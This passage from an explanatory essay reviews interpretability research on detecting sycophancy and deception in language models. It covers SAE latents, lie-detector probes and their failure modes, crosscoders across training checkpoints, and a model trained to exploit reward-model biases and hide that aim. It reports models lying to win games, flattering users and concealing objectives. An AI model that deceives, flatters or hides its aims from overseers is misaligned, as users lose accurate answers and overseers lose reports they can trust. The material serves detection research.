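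The praise was also extreme. One reply at level +3 begins "Dearest Supreme Being", and many others are long lists of superlatives. Bohacek and colleagues used passages like these to write new descriptions for latents whose automatic ones seemed poor. Almost any latent will seem to be about flattery if every passage a person sees is flattery. One latent's description changed from "Technical discussions of icons in programming contexts" to one about elevating people to iconic or legendary status. The four passages published for this latent contain the words "iconic", "icon", "Icon" and "iconoclastic". Both descriptions would fit a latent that is active on the letters "icon", and a question about arranging icons on a computer desktop would test that directly.

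### The Hypocrisy Gap

We could also look for a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it tells the user. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) do this with SAE latents in *The Hypocrisy Gap*. They first ask the model neutrally whether a stated answer to a question is correct, and train a probe on the latents to separate true answers from false ones. The probe gives a "truth direction" in latent space.

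Then a user confidently gives a wrong answer, and the model has to write a short explanation and end with a verdict on whether the user is right. For each question, $T$ measures how far the latents point along the truth direction when the neutral prompt states the correct answer, and $F$ is the same measurement averaged over the explanation. After putting both on a common scale, the team calculates

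$$H = T - F$$

If $H$ is large, the model's activations looked truthful under neutral questioning and less so while it was explaining itself to the user.

The AUROC for separating sycophantic from honest replies was 0.73 in a small Gemma model, 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B. The interval for Qwen ran from 0.49 to 0.61, so the score may be no better than guessing on that model. Even at an AUROC of 0.73, the score ranks a sycophantic reply below an honest one more than a quarter of the time, so it is far too unreliable for judging individual conversations.

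The paper's comparison makes the detector look somewhat better than it is. The baseline, which compares the probabilities of the two verdicts before the model writes anything, scored AUROCs of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.45 on the same three models. In Qwen, the baseline's 0.45 becomes 0.55 if we reverse the ranking, so it is about as informative as $H$. The baseline also uses only the prompt, while $F$ includes the tokens of the explanation and the verdict itself, and a person could classify every reply correctly by reading only the last line.

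Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that the truth direction may be specific to their neutral prompt and that averaging over the explanation can blur its stages. Either limitation could explain the modest results, even if the models represent the truth while agreeing with the user. They didn't test any latent with a sycophancy label.

### Adding trigger words and removing them

The "icon" example suggests a general test. If a latent responds to particular words, inserting a few of them into an unrelated text should activate it, and rewording a relevant text without them should switch it off. If it responds to a concept, neither change should affect its activation much.

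*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to latents that supposedly represent reasoning, and also explains why an SAE might capture words rather than concepts. Suppose every reasoning text contains the cue "wait", which contributes 1 unit along a fixed direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a typical length of 1, but it varies between texts and is spread over 400 perpendicular directions, so it contributes only about 0.05 units along each. With perpendicular latents and a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.4, the best sparse description reduces every strength by λ/2, or 0.2, and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. This leaves the cue at 0.8 but removes almost all of the rest of the reasoning, even though its total length was about the same as the cue's.

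Giving in to a user could have the same structure. A model can abandon a correct answer in all sorts of ways, but many of them start with "You're absolutely right".

In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues compared step-by-step solutions with ordinary web text and took the 100 latents that differed most as candidates. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that activate each latent most strongly. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the candidates became noticeably more active, including those with small effects. In the 14 configurations that the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% showed a large effect, meaning that their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

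The team took up to 20 of the remaining latents from each of these 14 configurations, 248 in all. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each latent responded to, along with texts to disprove it. Some texts were meant to activate the latent without containing any reasoning, and others reworded a reasoning text to keep the latent inactive. Many latents responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The team found counterexamples of both kinds for every latent and classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

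This standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a latent that follows a concept well could still have a few. Running the procedure on latents whose meaning is undisputed would show how many of them pass. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out latents that mix cue words with reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents across many latents. But the experiment does show that a large difference in a latent's activation between two sets of texts is poor evidence for its label.

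We don't know of any study that has applied both tests to sycophancy latents. Sun and colleagues say that existing interpretability work on sycophancy has only found directions and used them to reduce sycophancy. Both tests would be easy to write. One could use the reply "You're absolutely right to check, but 18 − 12 is 6", which adds the cue without the behaviour. The other could use "On reflection, I'd go with 5", which removes the cue but keeps the behaviour. A latent for giving in to the user should be active only on the second reply.

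The closest existing check tests probes rather than features. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares sycophancy probes with classifiers that use only a text's words. A rule based on whether the word "user" appears was right only 50–56% of the time, so that word alone doesn't explain the probes' success. But in one of the four models, Falcon-H1R, the word-based classifiers beat the probes by 8.7%, and *Sycophantic Anchors* suggests that this model's sycophancy may be mostly a matter of vocabulary.

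Other researchers have reworded the user's messages and measured the model's behaviour. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text and found that the kind of pressure mattered about twice as much as its exact wording. *SyPS* (2026) found that asking the model for an independent view reduced sycophancy on one dataset by 0.196 with the original sentence and by an average of 0.182 with paraphrases. Sycophancy thus seems to depend only modestly on exact phrasing, so a latent that stops responding to reworded pressure is probably missing much of the behaviour.

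## Does a deception feature detect lying?

Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Most of the deception features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet seem to respond to deception as a topic. A feature that is active on a spy novel may not indicate whether the model is lying when it tells a user that all the software tests passed, so using it as a lie detector requires separate evidence.

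### What a detector has to do

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, in which a model lies if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. In practice, researchers treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when it has no reason to lie. A detector should therefore be active when the model contradicts such an answer, but not when the model makes an honest mistake, summarises a fraud trial or writes dialogue for a con artist. It should also work on lies unlike the ones its makers used to build it.

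Some cases are hard to classify as lying or not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers often get a model to lie by describing a fictional scenario, and the model may be playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a false answer might be sincere.

Deception can be a strategy or a learned reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, but a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may just have learned that whining gets the door open. Some models in Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies, could be more like the dog. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes how they learned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. There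 is no obvious reason why this behaviour and a bluff should involve the same feature.

Two numbers matter for any detector: its hit rate (the share of lies it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of honest replies it flags). If lies are rare, even a low false alarm rate causes trouble. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 replies are lies, and a detector has a hit rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 96 lies and 999 honest replies, so the share of alarms that are real is

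$$\frac{96}{96 + 999} \approx 0.09$$

### Deception latents during a game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether latents with deception labels are active when a model lies to win a game. The model reads an invented record of a political game in which it is the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. They demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying, but the new president can pardon lies. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some played only a couple of games.

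For Gemma 2, the team used Google's public SAEs. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one latent, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. It doesn't necessarily detect lying, because the whole game is about secret roles. To count as a lie detector, it would have to be inactive when a player with the same role confesses.

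The evidence is fairly rough. The team uses words such as "rarely" and "most" to describe how often the latents were active, so we can't calculate hit rates. An appendix also lists two of the supposedly inactive latents as "consistently flagged", though this may refer to the keyword search that found them.

The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B along more than 100 latents from Goodfire's SAE whose labels related to deception, identity and concealment. They based this version of the game on snails and slugs to avoid political associations. Turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but turning down any single deception latent didn't stop it from lying about its team. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Turning "people falling for deception or trickery" up to its maximum could make the model lie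 when it otherwise wouldn't. The labels therefore seem to have some connection to lying, but none of these latents gave the researchers a usable way to prevent it.

A second experiment looks more positive, but its result may have more to do with trading than with deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts in which a stockbroker could trade on inside information. The overall pattern of latent activity separated prompts that led to a trade from prompts that led to a refusal, without the use of labels. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", and a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it.

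### Probes trained to recognise lies

Researchers can train a probe on examples of honest and dishonest replies instead of searching for a latent labelled as deception. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in 2025 using pairs of contrasting prompts. Its linear probes reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found an error in how the published code set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

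Apollo's probe was then compared with three other detectors. The first uses the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. The second is a new probe that reads the model's activations after it is asked whether it lied. The third is another language model that reads the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Each detector was scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it correctly leaves unflagged, so guessing gets 0.5.

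When prompts told or encouraged 31 models to lie on trivia questions, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. For the base versions of the models used in the next test, the two probes and the probability method had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85.

The harder test used models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned to hide something. One such model reasoned that its user was female, so it chose feminine endings in a French translation. When the user asked, it denied having any information about their gender. On these models, the two older detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, and the new probe scored 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

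In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that probes could also fail to transfer between kinds of lie. They trained probes on general examples of deception and tested them on four other settings using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROC scores from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The follow-up probes read the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in.

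| The lie | Ordinary probe | Follow-up probe | Follow-up probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two kinds of reply within each setting. But a probe trained on the same setting could separate them by recognising denials, without detecting whether those denials are lies.

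The scores near 0.1 are odd, because a probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 0.5. These probes rated the lie as more honest than the truth in almost nine out of ten comparisons. They had evidently learned something that was present in both settings but related to lying in opposite ways.

### What the probes may be detecting instead

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what that something might be. In many training sets, the honest reply is also the more likely one, or the one that follows instructions. A probe can then learn likelihood or obedience and appear to have learned honesty.

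For example, suppose a probe adds 1 point for a true statement and 2 for following instructions, and subtracts the same amounts for the opposites. In training, every honest reply is true and follows instructions, so it scores 3, while every dishonest reply is false and disobeys them, so it scores −3. The probe appears to separate them perfectly. Suppose the model is then asked to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but disobeys the instruction, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1. The reply "[11]" is false but follows it, so it scores −1 + 2 = 1. In every such pair, the probe ranks the false reply as more honest than the true one.

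The team used questions much like this one to test the effect of obedience. To test the effect of likelihood, they gave the model earlier examples in which false answers earned points, which made another false answer more likely. In a third test, the prompt introduced a persona who privately believes something false, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling the model to give that answer. Each of the eight existing probes they tried failed at least one of the three tests.

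They also had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The final dataset has 8,916 replies. At first, a probe could identify the false replies from the system prompt alone, because only the characters said false things. To prevent this, the team placed both the character's answer and the normal assistant's answer after the same character prompt. Many probes that could tell the two system prompts apart failed on these replies.

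This test counts the flat-earther's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false statement can harm a user whatever caused it. But a detector built to ignore fiction would do badly on their test even if it worked as intended. No detector can both flag role-played falsehoods and ignore them, so researchers have to decide whether such falsehoods are lies before they can count hits and false alarms.

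### SAE latents against plain probes

An SAE might still help if its latents let a probe rely on a few relevant concepts instead of misleading cues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. They measured whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved performance when they chose the best method for each task on separate validation data. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe was the best choice on the validation data for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

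The team also tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help: very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team found a strong enough alternative.

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for harmful requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise these requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new cases. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new cases. The SAE's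 reconstructions had also lost some of the relevant information. Replacing the original activations with them lowered a linear probe's score by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of data, but by 0.048 on the new cases.

Harmful intent isn't deception, but the DeepMind team mentions that Apollo also found plain probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Moustafa and colleagues found the two about equally good at detecting lies in Gemma-2-27B. None of these studies gives a reason to prefer SAE latents for detecting something that researchers can already label. Partly because of this work, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) gives a related example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

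In a discussion of DeepMind's report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to treating its result as a test of SAEs. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better probes. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. A latent for the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on those labels, but researchers could learn more about the model from it.

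I think the first objection is right about what the probing experiment can establish. But it doesn't justify using SAE latents as lie detectors, because someone who needs a detector cares mainly about whether it works.

### Finding patterns nobody was looking for

A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what concept to look for. Peng and others argue in *Position* (2025) that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know this in advance. In their view, SAEs have succeeded at tasks that involve discovering concepts, and the disappointing results come from tasks where researchers supply the concept themselves.

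In the DeepMind project, for example, the team compared harmful requests with harmless ones and noticed that one of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions without learning anything about harm. The team corrected the data, so the SAE contributed to the plain probes' excellent results.

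The SAE may not have been necessary even for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe. The argument for using SAEs for discovery is strongest when researchers use one to find a possible pattern that simpler methods would miss, then confirm it with a separate experiment.

Marks sees another use for SAEs when researchers know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. Suppose users in the training data are always right. A model that outputs what it represents as true will then give the same answers as one that outputs what the user believes, and a probe trained on those answers can't distinguish the two. If an SAE had understandable latents for both, a person could inspect them and remove the unwanted one. It is still unclear whether current SAEs can do this for sycophancy or deception.

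### Is the label wrong, or is there no deception feature?

Wrong labels would explain the results from the game well. Automatic labels describe the text on which a latent is most active, and text about deception mostly consists of stories, news and arguments about people who deceive. But a player who claims to be a loyal Liberal writes about trust and openness. If the model has a feature for its own false statements, searching the labels for "deception" could easily miss it.

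The model may also have no single feature of this kind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect that simpler forms of deception use separate mechanisms. They compare the harder case to a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens the way for another to attack. The program may find these moves through its general search and have no component for them. They don't consider this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but the example shows that a regular behaviour needn't have a matching feature. A model could likewise work out which answer wins the game and give it, using the same features it uses for any other plan.

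The poor transfer between kinds of lie fits this explanation, but it could also occur because the probes learned the wrong cue. Results from von Klinski and colleagues suggest the wrong cue is to blame in the case of false statements of fact. They trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, plus examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests for misleading cues and separated the characters' falsehoods from factual answers better than the older probes did. The models therefore seem to represent factual truth in a way that carries over between quite different situations.

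A direction for truth isn't a deception feature, because it might be active when the model quotes someone else's false claim and could miss a reply that misleads the user by omission. I expect detectors for false factual claims to keep improving as the training data gets better, but I see little evidence so far for one feature that covers every kind of deception.

A deception detector may sometimes be right not to flag a false statement. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to represent it as green, or might repeat the sentence automatically. In either case, a detector that looks for a conflict between belief and statement should find nothing.

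A latent labelled as deception that stays inactive during a lie isn't a reliable detector of that kind of lie, but the model may still have the relevant information. In the DeepMind experiment, no single latent captured harmful intent, yet a linear probe on the same layer detected it almost perfectly. The latent's inactivity also doesn't suggest that somebody scripted the lie. The Liars' Bench models learned through fine-tuning to give wrong answers after a man's name, and they could have done so without any general feature for deception.

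## At what stage of training are the features learned?

Templeton and colleagues found a flattery latent in a finished model, but their finding doesn't show when the model learned it. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. This is a form of model diffing, the comparison of two models' internals. If a direction is absent from the random starting weights but present at a later checkpoint, training must have produced it, so seeing it appear is the most direct evidence that the model learned it.

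### One dictionary for several checkpoints

If researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match up the latents, a latent that seems to appear halfway through pretraining may be one that the earlier SAE missed, because retraining an SAE changes many of its latents. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their final activations into next-token scores, fits a single dictionary to all the checkpoints.

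Researchers call such a dictionary a crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to follow a model through pretraining. They run the same text through every checkpoint. Let $a^\theta(x)$ be the activation for token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$. The encoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one strength for each latent, and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

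$$f_i(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta w_i^\theta \cdot a^\theta(x) + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = b^\theta + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^\theta$$

Here σ sets weak values to zero. A latent is active on the same tokens at every checkpoint, but its direction $d_i^\theta$ can change in angle or length between checkpoints. The sparsity penalty multiplies the latent's strength by the length of its direction, so the penalty shrinks the direction at checkpoints where it doesn't help to rebuild the activation. If a latent's direction has length 0.02 at step 0, 0.03 at step 512 and 0.6 at step 4,000, the feature probably formed between steps 512 and 4,000.

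Ge and colleagues checked that the length of a latent's direction is a fair measure of the feature's presence at a checkpoint. They trained probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when each latent was active. The probe's error tended to be smaller at checkpoints where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### When features form in pretraining

The team studied two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints of each, and the team used 32 of them, from the random starting weights at step 0 to the final model at step 143,000. Twenty of the 32 are from before step 10,000, when the models change fastest.

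Some latents in the middle layers were there from the start. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Their early presence fits the previous finding that SAEs also produce readable latents in untrained models. In the first two layers of the smaller model, where many latents respond to single tokens, most latents were of this sort.

Most latents in the middle layers began to form at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through pretraining. Some formed abruptly and others gradually, and they reached full strength at very different times. Once formed, most persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Their directions also swung round at about step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to where they had pointed before, and then turned only slowly. (These latents were still weak before step 1,000, so their earlier directions may not mean much.)

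The model's predictions improve fastest before any of this happens. Ge and colleagues found that in this early period the model learns little more than how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss comes close to the lowest value that these statistics alone allow, so it must learn something else to improve further. They suggest that the model starts to form sparse features in superposition at this point.

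More complex features tend to emerge later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 of the emerging latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated modestly with when the latents peaked (0.31), accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer among well-studied types of latents. Those that depend only on the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

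*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar progression in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using checkpoints from after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of pretraining. One latent shared by the first two checkpoints detects the fragment "ans", as in "vans". Later latents respond to groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift continues after the model's accuracy has levelled off.

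Ge and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these latents. To continue "The teachers near the desk", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared first, followed by latents that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk". Ablating a few tens of latents disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it.

Neither study looked for flattery or deception, and both followed base models. A general flattery feature has to depend on who is speaking to whom, so one might expect it to form fairly late in pretraining, but that is a guess from the general pattern.

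### Latents that look new after post-training

A crosscoder can also compare a base model with the assistant that developers made from it. Each latent then has two directions, and researchers have judged how new it is by comparing their lengths:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

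A value of 0.5 means the lengths are equal, and a value of 1 means the latent has no direction in the base model. Earlier researchers found many latents close to 1 and suspected that post-training had introduced these concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the older sparsity penalty can produce values near 1 even when the base model already has the concept.

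They call one cause complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept extends the activation by 1 unit in the chat model and by 0.2 units in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.4. Training minimises $(s - p)^2 + 0.4p$, where $s$ is the concept's true size in a model and $p$ is how much of it the latent rebuilds. The minimum is at $p = s - 0.2$, which is 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Δ is then 1, so the latent looks entirely new.

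The other cause, latent decoupling, is that the crosscoder can represent a concept shared by both models as two latents, one for each model. A single shared latent at strength 1, with a direction of length 1 in each model, has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two latents at the same strength, one with a direction of length 1 only in the base model and the other with a direction of length 1 only in the chat model, also have a total penalty of 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the pair looks like one concept lost and another gained.

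To detect both problems, the team measures how well the latent's chat direction explains the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2$$

They calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide $\beta^{\text{base}}$ by it. In the shrinkage example, the latent rebuilds 0.8 units, so $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The ratio is 0.2, which correctly shows that the base model has the concept at a fifth of its strength in the chat model. A truly new latent would have a ratio near zero.

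Minder and colleagues propose training crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalise the lengths of their directions. This removes the pressure to shrink a short direction to zero. It also makes a shared latent preferable to a pair of separate ones, which would take up two of the limited places. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that the older crosscoder marked as existing only in the chat model failed the team's tests. Most of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

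The team then took the BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific, added them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. At the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of these latents closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. Over whole replies, even the crosscoder's full set of latents closed only 59% of the gap, so the crosscoder misses much of what post-training changes.

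Several of the latents that do seem specific to chat represent different reasons to refuse a request. Another is active when the user asks about the model's own feelings, and another when the user says something false. A model needs to recognise that a user's claim is false both to correct the user and to humour them knowingly. There is also a latent for instructions to summarise, although the team doesn't test whether it stays active while the model writes the summary. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

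Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the fix, a crosscoder can't distinguish a latent that post-training created from an older one that has become active in different situations. If a base model has a direction for courtiers flattering an emperor, and the assistant also uses it when praising a user's poem, it might appear in the crosscoder as a new latent.

### Recognising that somebody is being addressed

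A model might also keep a feature from pretraining but learn to do something new with it. Sun and colleagues tested this with addressivity, the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for the way an utterance is directed at somebody. Post-training teaches a model to satisfy the person it is replying to, and they suspected that this training links recognising an addressee to sycophancy.

The researchers studied base and post-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find latents, they built pairs of prompts that differed in only one cue. For example, one prompt might ask the model to respond to the user while the other asked it to continue the text, or one might attribute an opinion to "I" and the other to "my friend". For the post-trained models, they also compared the correct chat format with unfamiliar ones. For each cue, they selected the latent whose activity rose most when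 there was an addressee and the one whose activity rose most when there wasn't. They found the same latents when they used new prompts with different wording.

The team then altered each model's weights so that no layer could write along a chosen latent's direction. In most cases, this made the model worse at identifying whom the next speaker in a group conversation was addressing. Unaltered base and post-trained models were about equally good at this task, so the ability seems to come from pretraining.

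In the post-trained models, steering shifted sycophancy significantly in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma and 54 of 60 for Llama. In the base models, it did so in 0 of 32 for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. The base models have fewer comparisons because they have no chat format to test and can't hold the debates in one of the benchmarks. The post-trained Llama's total counts one latent twice because it ranked first for two cues.

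The table shows the effect of the latents for conversational instructions, which were the strongest overall. The "flips" columns give the percentage of correct answers that the model abandoned when the user objected. The "validation" columns compare how often the model and human commenters validated people who described a conflict in which others judged them to be in the wrong. They give the model's rate minus the commenters' rate, in percentage points.

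| Model | Flips: steered away from an addressee | Flips: unsteered | Flips: steered towards an addressee | Validation: steered away | Validation: unsteered | Validation: steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 61 | 58 | 56 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma, post-trained | 74 | 75 | 85 | 41 | 50 | 81 |
| Llama, base | 29 | 48 | 52 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama, post-trained | 67 | 72 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 62 |

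The unsteered base models validate people about as often as human commenters do, as one would expect of models trained to imitate online text. The base Llama model is an exception to the general pattern, because steering it away from an addressee greatly reduced its flips. Some of the link between addressees and giving in may therefore exist before post-training.

The comparison between base and post-trained models isn't entirely fair, because Sun and colleagues chose separate latents for each model and usually steered the post-trained ones more strongly. In the table, the steering towards an addressee was ten times as strong in the post-trained Gemma as in the base version, and it lowered the post-trained model's accuracy on the original questions from 71.5% to 66.6%. But steering strength can't explain the whole difference between the models. For the latent that responds to "I", the base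 Gemma was steered slightly more strongly, yet its validation score stayed at 4 while the post-trained model's rose from 50 to 62.

As a control, the team steered the post-trained models with random latents, at the same layers and strengths, on 100 examples per benchmark. The random latents didn't produce the same consistent pattern, but they had a large effect in one case. In debates, the post-trained Llama changed its position after an average of 3.35 turns without steering. Random latents, at the strength used for the chat-format latent, reduced that average to 2.22. The chat-format latent itself reduced the average by much less on the full benchmark, from 2.77 to 2.63. That steering made Llama change its position sooner is therefore poor evidence that addressees play a special role. Steering away from an addressee provides better evidence, because it made Llama keep its position longer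 and random latents didn't. The team did not run this control on the base models.

To avoid comparing different latents, the team also used one latent from each base model to steer both its base and post-trained versions. In Gemma, steering increased agreement with a user's wrong answer by 2.5 percentage points before post-training and 36 points after it. In Llama, steering barely changed agreement in either version, but it made the model side more often with people who were in the wrong, by 20 points before post-training and 37 points after it. Post-training seems to have strengthened a link between the latent and sycophancy that was already present in Llama and almost absent in Gemma.

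In the questions about wrong answers, the user is never right, so the results can't distinguish sycophancy from a general tendency to agree. A direction that simply made the model say "yes" more often would give the same result.

The team also found a sycophancy latent in each pair of models and measured how much its activity fell when they ablated the addressee latent. On the moral judgements, its activity fell by 9% in the base Gemma and 74% in the post-trained one, and by 64% and 100% in the corresponding Llama models. On the factual questions, it fell by 98% in the post-trained Llama but rose in both versions of Gemma. The SAE used for these measurements was trained on the base model, so it could miss directions that exist only after post-training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest repeating the work with crosscoders.

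### Demonstrations and the name "John"

In the same study, Sun and colleagues ran a training experiment that helps separate the stages of post-training. They trained base versions of Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters first on demonstrations in which the user's turns were labeled "John", and then on preferences between answers.

Demonstrations alone made the models much more sycophantic on most measures. In the larger model, the validation score rose from 4 to 45 after the demonstrations, and preference training raised it only to 49. Its flip rate hardly changed, starting at 58% and moving to 59% after the demonstrations and 55% after preference training. The smaller model's flip rate rose from 2% to 63% after the demonstrations alone. This fits what Yang and colleagues found in three other open models.

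The models' sycophancy was not specific to John, although the smaller model's later layers paid less attention to the label "John" than to names that were not in its training.

### Behaviour that researchers plant

Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model themselves, so that they know when it arose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. They tested how well auditors could discover the hidden aim. Other researchers later reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the weights and training data.

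An independent researcher used this public version to look for latents linked to the concealment. Each of the 3,573 pairs in the data has two replies to the same prompt, one that hides the aim and one that admits it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each reply, ran an SAE on the average, and tested which latents differed between the two sets. With 65,536 latents, a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce over 3,000 false positives by chance, so the researcher divided the threshold by the number of latents, which gives 0.00000076. Forty-three latents reportedly passed. One of the five listed as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the corrected threshold, so the exact count is doubtful.

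The researcher then ran the same replies through the model as it was before the concealment training. The table shows how much more active four latents were on the concealing replies:

| Latent | Before concealment training | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.017 |
| 6725 (stock phrases about being an AI) | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 53054 (praising a question, then avoiding it) | 0.020 | 0.040 |
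| 57634 (not one of the 43) | 0.028 | 0.017 |

Some of these differences existed before the concealment training. The model in the "before" column had already been through ordinary post-training, though, so the comparison doesn't show which latents formed during pretraining. Even latent 33404 was already in the SAE, which comes from the earlier model, so the concealment training changed when that latent was active and did not create a new direction.

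The results may also reflect wording more than concealment. The model read ready-made replies, which it had probably seen in training, and did not have to hide anything while reading them. The differences disappeared when the researcher included the whole conversation. Without steering or ablation, we also can't tell whether any of the latents help the model conceal its aim.

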